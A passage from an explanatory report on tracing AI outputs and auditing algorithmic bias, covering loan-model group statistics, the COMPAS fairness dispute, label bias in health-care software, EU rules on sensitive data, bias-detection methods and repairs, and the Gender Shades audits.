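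Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors by starting from an unsupported sentence in the final report and checking whether the notes the last agent received supported it. If they did, the researchers moved back to the agent that wrote those notes and repeated the check. This method combines citations with a log of each agent's inputs and outputs. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of all AI-Q's errors were claims that the agent's inputs did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

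The diagnosis suggested two possible repairs, either giving the orchestrator original excerpts instead of other agents' notes or telling it not to use uncited information. Each raised citation recall by about five points, from 64.5% to nearly 70%, on a larger set of 50 questions. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true gain could be quite different. The language model's judgments of the errors also matched those of human reviewers on only 76% of 50 sentences. Even so, Hirsch and colleagues traced a bad output to a likely cause and then found an easy repair, a result that few of the other methods have produced.

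### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Which training examples probably made the output more likely | Someone with the weights, the training data and a lot of computing power | Estimates may not match what happens after retraining |
| OLMoTrace | Where the same words appear in the training data | Someone with the full training data, or a user of a model whose provider offers the tool | A match may not be a cause, and paraphrases don't match |
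| Attribution graphs | Some of the steps in the calculation, if experiments on the model confirm them | Someone with the weights and a trained analyst | Informative on about a quarter of prompts in the 2025 work |
| Stated reasoning | What the model wrote before answering | Anyone to whom the provider shows it | Often omits what changed the answer |
| Citations | Whether a source supports a claim | Anyone who can open the source | Many cited pages don't support the claim |

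The bank probably rents its chatbot's model from a provider that publishes neither the weights nor the training data. If so, the bank could use only the last two methods itself and would have to ask the provider to try the others.

A tin of fish is ordinarily called traceable if the code on its lid can be used to identify the boat that caught it. None of these methods can trace everything a language model writes to its source in this way. OLMoTrace comes close for wording because it reliably finds where a phrase occurs in the training data, but it can't show which occurrence, if any, influenced the output. Attribution graphs sometimes identify real causes, but these are steps inside the model and don't lead back to a document. A correct citation leads to a document that supports the claim, but the model may have learned the claim in training and found the document afterwards.

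Answers based on retrieved documents are the easiest to trace. If the bank logged the documents the chatbot retrieved, it can search them for the mortgage claim. Suppose it finds an outdated leaflet that promises free early repayment. It can then run the question 20 times with the leaflet and 20 times without it. If the false claim appears 18 times with the leaflet and never without it, the leaflet is almost certainly a cause. Running the same test on a claim that comes from training would mean retraining the model without the suspect documents, which is far too expensive for a single complaint.

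## Using accuracy figures, records and explanations to find bias

The lender's loan model was right about 90.3% of the 10,000 applicants in its test. A single figure like this can hide a group of people for whom the model works badly. To find such a group, the lender needs what researchers call disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group or condition. It can proceed in four steps:

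1. Choose the groups to compare.
2. Split the test results and calculate the same figures for each group.
3. Check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.
4. Use records and explanations to look for the cause.

### Splitting the loan results

The lender can start by comparing groups defined by the characteristics that discrimination law protects. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) lists six that EU directives protect: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The lender should add any groups it has reason to worry about from its own records, such as people whose files have blank fields.

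Suppose it compares two ethnic groups at its threshold of 20%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Defaulted | 800 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 560 | 100 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 360 | 270 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 81.5% |
| Recall | 70% | 50% |
| Precision | 60.9% | 27.0% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% |

The model wrongly flags reliable borrowers in group B three times as often as those in group A, and it catches a smaller share of B's defaulters. These differences are hard to see in the overall false positive rate of 7%, because four in five applicants belong to group A.

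For group B, the model is less accurate than flagging nobody, which would be right 90% of the time in either group. The lender could easily overlook this, along with the 270 reliable borrowers who lose their loans, because the model still saves it money. If a default costs four units and a lost customer costs one, the model's mistakes on group B cost 100 × 4 + 270 = 670 units, compared with 800 for flagging nobody.

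Some gap between groups will nearly always appear by chance. For two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For the false positive rate, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reliable borrowers in the two groups, 7,200 and 1,800. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 8 to 12 points. The estimate of the 20-point gap in recall is less precise, with an interval of about 12 to 28 points, because group B has only 200 defaulters. Both intervals exclude zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain either gap.

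### Small groups and many comparisons

Group B is large enough for a clear answer. If it were smaller and the model made errors at the same rates, the lender would know much less:

| Group size | Interval for a false positive rate of 15% | Interval for a recall of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13–17% | 43–57% |
| 200 | 11–21% | 30–70% |
| 40 | 7–30% | 15–85% |

(These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the simple formula used for the loan model's overall recall.)

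A group of 40 contains only about four defaulters, so its recall figure is almost useless. A lender that finds "no significant difference" for such a group should not present this as evidence that the model treats the group equally. It can pool several years of applications or collect more test cases. If it can do neither, it can publish the counts and say that the group is too small to judge.

Groups also shrink quickly when characteristics are combined. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 subgroups, which would average 250 people and 25 defaulters each in the lender's test. Some of these subgroups are still worth checking, because a model can work tolerably well for women and for group B but badly for women in group B.

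The more groups the lender compares, the more false alarms it will get. If it tests 20 independent differences at the usual 5% level and none of them is real, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The lender can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.25% for each. It can also treat a significant result as provisional and test it again on new applicants. It should also choose its groups and metrics before running the tests.

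### Looking for the cause

The group figures show that the model has a fault but not its cause. The obvious place to start is the 270 reliable borrowers in group B whom the model flagged. The log shows that 180 of them have a missing credit-history field, the same kind of gap that produced the Vienna applicant's false zero.

The 180 wrongly flagged borrowers with the missing field are weak evidence by themselves, because the field might be missing just as often for the borrowers the model cleared. Suppose it is missing for 300 of group B's 1,800 reliable borrowers. The model then wrongly flagged 180 of those 300, or 60%, but only 90 of the 1,500 with complete files, or 6%. That 6% false positive rate is close to group A's 5%, so the missing field is very likely a cause of the gap between the groups.

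To test this suspicion, the lender can obtain the true credit histories for a sample of the 180, enter them and run the same model version again. If a borrower's score falls below 20%, the missing field caused that flag. The build records should show how the developers treated blanks, and the credit agency may know why blanks are more common in group B. Perhaps many of the group's members recently moved from abroad and their credit records were not transferred.

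Someone using only an attribution method could easily have missed the pattern, because the method might have output "short credit history" for each of the 180 borrowers, which looks like a sensible reason to refuse someone. Somebody has to combine the group figures with the records to see the pattern.

The missing field might not explain why the model catches only half of group B's defaulters. The training data may have contained too few people from group B for the model to learn what predicts default among them. The lender can check this by counting the people from group B in that data.

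### The COMPAS dispute

Groups A and B default at the same rate, 10%. When two groups' rates differ, people can disagree about whether the same figures show bias. The best-known case is Rudin's example, COMPAS, the secret formula for predicting new arrests.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation tested it. Florida has strong open-records laws, so ProPublica could obtain the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County. It kept those who had been scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records. It treated any score above 4 out of 10 as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. ProPublica never saw the formula, but it needed only the scores and outcomes to compare error rates:

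| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Recall | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 45% of those who were Black and 23% of those who were white as higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that about six in ten flagged defendants reoffended whatever their race, so a flag meant much the same for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder from other researchers, argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show that COMPAS itself was racially biased.

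*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff incorrectly and so included too many reoffenders in its data. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changed precision but barely affected the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

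The finding also does not depend on where ProPublica put the threshold. When it counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

### Why both sides had a point

Suppose a risk score takes only two values, 60% and 20%, and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 defendants. A court flags everyone who scores 60%.

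| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60% | 500 people, 300 reoffend | 250 people, 150 reoffend |
| Score of 20% | 500 people, 100 reoffend | 750 people, 150 reoffend |
| Share who reoffend | 40% | 30% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 75% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 100/700 = 14% |

A score of 60% means the same in both groups, but the court wrongly flags people in group X more than twice as often. This happens because more people in group X have that score, and four in ten people with that score never reoffend.

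The court could lower group X's false positive rate to 14% by flagging only 214 of the 500 people who score 60%, chosen at random. It would then treat people with the same score differently depending on their group, and its recall in group X would drop from 75% to 32%.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict follows from arithmetic. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of the group who reoffend, then in any group

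false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they can't have both the same recall and the same false positive rate. Suppose COMPAS had a precision of 61% and a recall of 63% for everyone. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, its false positive rates would be 42% and 26%. That 16-point gap is most of the 21-point gap that ProPublica found.

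Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores used as probabilities, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who turn out to reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out not to reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

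A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those cases. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's.

This theorem does not excuse every gap between groups. The lender's groups A and B have the same base rate, so the theorem does not force the model to flag reliable borrowers in group B three times as often. Even where base rates differ, large gaps are not inevitable. With a precision and recall of 90% for both groups of defendants, Chouldechova's formula gives false positive rates of 10% and 6%. A more accurate model can therefore greatly reduce the conflict, if the data allow one.

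### What the developer has to choose and disclose

When the criteria conflict, someone has to decide which matters most for the purpose at hand. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend any criterion.

How a score is used often suggests which measure to compare across groups. If a judge or a lender reads the score as a probability, it has to be calibrated for each group. Otherwise the same score means different things for different groups, which gives the reader a reason to take a person's group into account. If a flag leads directly to a penalty, the false positive rate matters more, because it measures how often people in each group are flagged undeservedly. For example, if flagged defendants spent 30 days longer in jail, then with ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would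 not reoffend would spend an average of 6.4 days longer in jail than white defendants who would not reoffend (30 × 0.214, the difference in false positive rates).

Some employers and universities use a different criterion, statistical parity, under which the system selects the same share of each group. Chouldechova considers it suitable where the law requires or encourages proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

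Whichever fairness criterion a developer chooses, readers need enough information to dispute the choice. The developer should publish the usual accuracy statement, with separate counts for each group. It should also disclose which criterion it chose, who chose it and why, and how the model performs on the main criteria it did not choose.

The counts are the most useful because readers can use them to calculate the base rate, precision, recall and false positive rate themselves. Readers learn almost nothing from a statement such as "We tested the model for fairness and found no bias."

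### When the label is biased

All these comparisons treat the label as the truth. COMPAS predicts new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, arrest records exaggerate the difference in offending. Comparing the scores with the arrests cannot reveal this.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reported a biased label in American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. The researchers studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically selected for enrolment anyone whose risk score was in the top 3%.

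At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The software's developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. It had no racial rule that would explain the difference.

That assumption holds less well for Black patients, who have poorer access to care. In the hospital's data, they had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients on average (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540). They also made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits.

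*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a test against its own label would have missed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they knew the label and could compare the scores with a different measure of need, drawn from diagnoses and laboratory tests. Researchers who study commercial software rarely have both kinds of information. ProPublica, for example, could show that COMPAS made different errors for different groups, but it could not inspect how the developers built the score.

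Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. They also trained new models on the same data with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk patients were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. This improvement is smaller than in the simulation, partly because a model has to predict illness in advance, while the simulation used patients' actual health.

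The software's developer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Together with the researchers, it tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing the label reduced the bias, measured as the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score, by 84%. This figure indicates that the new scores were much fairer, but it doesn't measure whether anyone's health improved.

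Developers could catch such faults much earlier. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped manufacturers would run basic audits before a product reaches a patient. An audit need not use much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that compares how well a model can learn different labels for each group. The paper reports that data from 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, was enough to identify the least biased label among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses.

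The choice of inputs also matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem using the same kind of hospital programme. For example, last year's spending helps a model predict next year's costs, but may make it less likely to select sick people who could not get care.

### Getting data on people's groups

The lender can compare ethnic groups only if it knows who belongs to them, and European companies usually don't. It needs this information even if its model leaves ethnicity out, because other inputs can stand in for ethnicity. Van Bekkum gives the example of a Dutch agency that looks for fraud among students who receive a higher grant because they say they live away from their parents. Its system uses a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. These inputs look neutral, and the agency needs ethnicity data to check whether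 their combination singles out certain ethnic groups. In the real audit behind this example, the auditors had no such data and tested other groups instead, which gives only a first impression.

The GDPR in principle prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on its list of sensitive data. The Dublin company can therefore compare applicants under 25 with older ones, or women with men, without special permission.

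Consent is a poor way around the prohibition. Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum explain in *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* that someone applying for a mortgage may feel pressured to agree, so the consent would generally be invalid. If people are free to refuse, many will, and those who agree may not be representative.

The AI Act therefore contains an exception. The EU AI Act's *Article 10* will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which the July 2026 amendments added, lets these providers use sensitive data for this purpose when it is strictly necessary. They must meet six conditions:

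- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit the reuse of the data and protect it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people bound to confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
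- The provider's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The Act's original exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Van Bekkum noted that this excluded a Dutch dating app, which the national human rights institute had told to correct its algorithm. Article 4a extends the exception to deployers and to other AI systems, on the same conditions, if the suspected bias is likely to cause the kinds of harm listed in Article 10. The dating app and the Vienna bank could probably now use the exception. The extension allows such tests but expressly does not require them.

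Opponents of an exception argue that storing sensitive data threatens privacy. Thieves could steal the data, and companies could use the exception as a pretext for collecting data they want for other reasons. Opponents add that the exception might achieve little, because people may find a bias without knowing how to remove it. Supporters reply that without the data, discrimination continues and nobody can prove it.

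The objection is strong against a permanent register of every applicant's ethnicity, but a bias test needs much less data. A sample of 2,000 people from group B was enough to measure the false positive rate to within about two percentage points. A bank could collect the data for such a sample, keep it separate from its lending files and delete it after the test. The conditions in Article 4a push companies towards roughly this approach.

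The same conditions also make some useful checks harder. Read literally, the ban on access by others would stop the Vienna bank from sending its ethnicity data to the Dublin company, so the bank would have to run the comparison itself. The ban could also keep the data from an outside auditor. A company that deletes the data after correcting a bias has to collect it again to check whether the bias has returned.

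### Whether explanations reveal bias to software

A lender without data on ethnicity might hope to find bias by reading explanations of its model's predictions. Somebody might notice, for example, that the model gives a lot of weight to postcodes. Explanations have worked fairly well for finding bias in experiments where the researchers knew which bias to look for.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied models that label online comments as toxic or harmless. They took comments that mention a race, gender or religion, replaced the group words with those for a different group, and measured how much the model's probability changed. A large change means the prediction depended on the group. They then checked whether 16 variants of attribution methods gave the group words high scores in the same comments.

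The best methods could identify biased predictions. In one test of 4,000 predictions about comments mentioning race, the half that a gradient-based method scored highest changed by an average of 5.02 percentage points after the swap, compared with 0.09 for the other half. Asking a language model to judge which predictions were biased worked much worse. The small model Qwen3-4B picked out only 86 of the 4,000, and these changed less than the rest.

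The explanations did not reliably identify the fairest of several models. Swapping the group words in a validation set and measuring the change worked better and often took less computing. Measures based on the explanations also did no better than chance at predicting which models had the largest differences in error rates between groups. The method therefore has modest practical benefit, because an auditor who already has a list of group words can swap them instead.

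A bias that nobody suspects is much harder to find. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image models on data with planted signals, such as a text tag, a stripe or a slight blur on hand X-rays. They confirmed that the models relied on these signals, then tried three kinds of explanation: attributions, concept-based explanations and rankings of influential training examples. None was effective at revealing a signal the user did not already know about, especially one that was hard to see, like the blur. Attributions also sometimes made a model appear to rely on a planted signal when it did not.

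In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) got better results by starting from the model's mistakes. One of their models learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Their method breaks the network's internal activity into recurring visual patterns and calculates how each pattern would have to change to correct each mistake. If correcting missed waterbirds usually means adding a pattern, and correcting landbirds mistaken for waterbirds means removing it, the pattern is a suspected source of bias. It may be something that usually accompanies waterbirds, such as the sea.

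The main suspect patterns did mostly show backgrounds. When the researchers suppressed them, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose by up to 17.9 percentage points, which is good evidence that the model had relied on them. The method worked less well for a model that recognised blond hair and had learned to rely on gender. The suspect patterns' correlation with gender was only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other patterns. The method also needs correctly labelled test images, and a person has to look at each suspect pattern and work out what it represents.

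### Whether people notice

Experiments with people have been less encouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's calculation helps people catch its errors. Across a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two or eight inputs, and whether participants could see its formula or only its prediction.

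People who saw the formula with two inputs were better at predicting what the model would do, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information overwhelmed people. The formula was a perfectly faithful explanation of an interpretable model, so faithfulness alone doesn't make people notice errors.

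Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a similar test with 457 American hospital clinicians in 2023. Each clinician diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in nine patients from case descriptions. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps on the X-rays showed which areas the model had used.

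The researchers also gave the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. One diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over because of their age. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was too small to rule out chance. The heat maps often highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, but the clinicians mostly failed to take this as a warning. Two-thirds of them had not known that an AI model could be systematically biased.

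In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people group figures instead of explanations of single cases. Their dashboard showed how a job-matching system treated different groups, using invented data with known biases. Of 70 participants, half human resources staff and half job seekers, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they chose. Another 14 gave unclear answers, often naming "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong.

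A success rate of 60% is respectable for people who had used the tool for about 15 minutes, but the study had no comparison group without the dashboard. Participants also had a poor understanding of how the fairness measures worked, with a median test score of 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Neither their scores nor their confidence predicted whether they would find the disadvantaged group, though people who spent more time on the tasks did better. Verheyden and colleagues reasonably conclude that such users can point to a problem but may not be ready to choose between fairness criteria.

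Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from whether people or software knew what to look for. Wang and colleagues told their software exactly which words to check, while Adebayo's users had to recognise a signal that could have been anything. The form of the evidence also matters. The dashboard ranked the groups, so participants mainly had to read off the worst result. Jabbour's clinicians saw one patient at a time, and a pneumonia diagnosis in one 85-year-old could not show them that the model gave the same diagnosis to everyone over 80. Splitting the model's errors by age would have revealed the pattern immediately.

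## Correcting the system and checking that the correction worked

The lender's model wrongly flags reliable borrowers in group B three times as often as those in group A, and missing credit histories are a likely cause. Raising the threshold for group B until the two false positive rates match would not address that cause. The model already catches only half of group B's defaulters and would then catch even fewer, and people with blank files would still get scores based on a false history. Ghani, Rodolfa and colleagues observe that, in practice, repairing bias often means only enforcing one arbitrarily chosen fairness metric. They recommend finding and changing the design choice that caused the problem.

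### Which repair fits which cause

| Cause | Repair | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipeline feeds the model wrong values | Correct the data or the pipeline | Low, once someone has found the fault | The model may never have met the corrected values in training |
| The label measures the wrong thing | Choose another label and retrain | New outcome data and a complete new test | The new label can have its own bias |
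| The training data contain too few people from a group | Collect more examples | Time, money and some loss of privacy | The new examples may not be typical of the group |
| The training data link a group too strongly to an outcome | Reweight the examples and retrain | Low | A few examples can dominate, and other groups can lose out |
| The model relies on an input it should ignore | Edit or remove the input | Minutes in an interpretable model, retraining in others | Related inputs can stand in for it |
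| The scores rank people well, but the cut-off is wrong | Move the threshold | Almost nothing | One kind of error falls and the other rises |
| A network relies on an internal concept, such as a photo's background | Remove the concept and retrain | An expert's time, plus retraining | The network can find a substitute |
| No repair works, or the purpose is unsound | Withdraw the system | Any benefit the system brought | The old procedure may be just as biased |

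A correction that addresses the wrong cause of an error won't fix it. Adding more data from Black patients would not have helped the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because its label, cost, understated those patients' needs.

### Repairing the loan model

Suppose the lender's software, like the Vienna bank's, has been storing a zero whenever the credit history is blank. The lender changes the software to store "missing" as a separate value and retrains the model on data that include loans with blank histories, so that the model can learn how those borrowers repay. Until the new version is ready, loan officers decide applications with blank histories by hand.

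Suppose also that the new model clears 162 of the 180 reliable borrowers in group B whom the old one had wrongly flagged with a blank file, and that nothing else changes:

| | Group B before | Group B after | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 270 | 108 | 360 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| Precision | 27.0% | 48.1% | 60.9% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 89.6% | 92.5% |

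The difference in false positive rates is now one percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 2.2, so chance could explain the remaining difference. The model's mistakes on group B cost the lender 100 × 4 + 108 = 508 units, down from 670.

The repair has not improved recall. The model still misses half of group B's defaulters, compared with 30% of group A's, so this gap must have another cause. If the training data contain too few people from group B, the lender needs to lend to more of them and wait to see who repays. Lowering the threshold for group B would catch more defaulters immediately, but it would also flag more of the reliable borrowers whom the lender has just cleared.

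A real repair would probably have side effects. Some of the 100 defaulters that the old model caught may also have had blank files, and the new model might miss them, which would lower recall. "Missing" could also become a proxy for membership of group B, because blanks are more common in that group. If borrowers with blank files default slightly more often in the training data, the model will rate everyone with a blank file as riskier, including people whose files are blank only because their records did not follow them from abroad.

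Correcting the model doesn't change its past decisions. The Vienna bank can use its log to find the 70 people with blank histories it refused, obtain their true histories, rerun the model and offer a new decision to anyone it should have approved. The work is small compared with the harm of wrongly refusing someone a mortgage.

### Why the retest needs new applicants

The lender's developers might try ten ways of handling blanks and keep the one that gives the best figures on the original 10,000 applicants. Some of that method's advantage would come from happening to suit those particular people. Testing the method on new applicants would show how much of the improvement is real.

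The lender should also run the old version on the new applicants. Suppose it had compared 20 subgroups of 100 reliable borrowers each, and the true false positive rate was 7% in all of them. The worst subgroup would typically show a rate of about 12% by chance alone. If the lender then tried to repair the model for that subgroup and retested it on new people, the rate would probably fall to around 7% even if the repair had done nothing. The old version would also score about 7% on the new people, so running both versions would show that the model hadn't improved.

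The lender has to wait a year for new results on who repays. It also has to approve some applicants whom the model flags, or it will never learn which of them were reliable. With the repaired model, about 58% of flagged applicants default. If the lender approved 200 of them at random, about 117 would default and 83 would repay. Each default costs four units and each customer kept saves one, so this would cost 117 × 4 − 83 = 385 units.

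Within days, the lender can run both versions on recent applications with blank histories and count how many each one flags, since this doesn't require knowing who will repay. The counts would show whether the software change works as intended, but not whether the new decisions are right.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others. Suppose Vitry and colleagues' bird model had trained on 500 photographs each of waterbirds and landbirds, with the background matching the bird 95% of the time. There would be 475 waterbirds on water and only 25 on land, and the reverse for landbirds. To break the link between bird and background, developers give each photograph the weight

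w = P(label) × P / P(label and background)

If birds and backgrounds were unrelated, each of the four combinations would contain 250 photographs. Each waterbird on land therefore gets a weight of 250/25 = 10, and each waterbird on water gets 250/475 ≈ 0.53. With these weights, all four combinations count equally, so the background no longer helps predict the bird.

Giving 25 photographs as much influence as 475 magnifies any mistakes in their labels. If five of the 25 have the wrong label, they count as 50 errors. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) note in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* that such large weights can make training unstable, so they also alter some of the common photographs, for instance by mixing a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

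### Editing a model's internal concepts

Enouen and Galhotra worked with concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", and then use those scores to choose a label. Six people looked through the concepts that such models had learned and marked the ones that had nothing to do with birds. The researchers then compared ways of using this feedback. For one type of model, which had only about 10 to 30 concepts, accuracy in the worst-performing group of bird photographs was:

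| Version | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% |
| Marked concepts removed | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% |
| Removed, then retraining with new weights | 55.6% |
| Removed, then retraining with new weights and altered images | 51.9% |

Removing the concepts made this model worse, probably because it had relied so heavily on backgrounds that it had learned little else. Another type of model, with 100 to 200 concepts, improved slightly after removal, from 71.9% to 74.4%. After people removed "forest" and "beach", ordinary retraining let the model recreate the shortcut with "bamboo" and "water".

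The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for the best two versions, so the difference between 55.6% and 51.9% means little. A repair can also make other results worse. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where a language model chose the concepts to remove, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. A developer who deletes a suspicious concept without retesting could easily release a worse model.

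### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence that publishing results by group leads companies to repair their systems comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist classified their skin types. The study then compared errors for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

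None of the companies had published accuracy figures for these products in their documentation. Overall, the products identified gender correctly 88% to 94% of the time, but they were wrong for 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. To check whether poorer photographs explained the difference, the researchers looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality and included many people of both skin types. The pattern was much the same.

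The researchers sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original study had not named, Amazon and Kairos:

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
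|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's product went from about 56 errors on this group to about 4, a drop too large to be explained by chance. The companies also reduced their errors for this group without lowering overall accuracy.

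It is harder to show that the publicity caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos make a poor comparison group because nobody had tested their systems on these faces in 2017. They may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. The stronger evidence is that all three named companies released new versions within seven months, and that IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced theirs. The study probably at least made them act sooner. Naming several competitors together probably helped, since none would want to be the only one that had not improved.

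The retest used the same 1,270 faces. The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, but their paper described the collection well enough for someone to rebuild it, so the products may have improved more on these faces than on others. IBM ran its own version of the test, counting only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the retest.

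The repair didn't necessarily extend to other tasks. When NIST later tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Collecting more varied faces also compromised people's privacy. IBM built a new dataset from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to help train face recognition software.

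The conditions favoured correction because the fault was easy to understand, newspapers covered it, and customers, unlike welfare applicants, could switch to a competitor.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been choosing them by hand, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. If an application was flagged, investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home, but a flag did not mean a refusal. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

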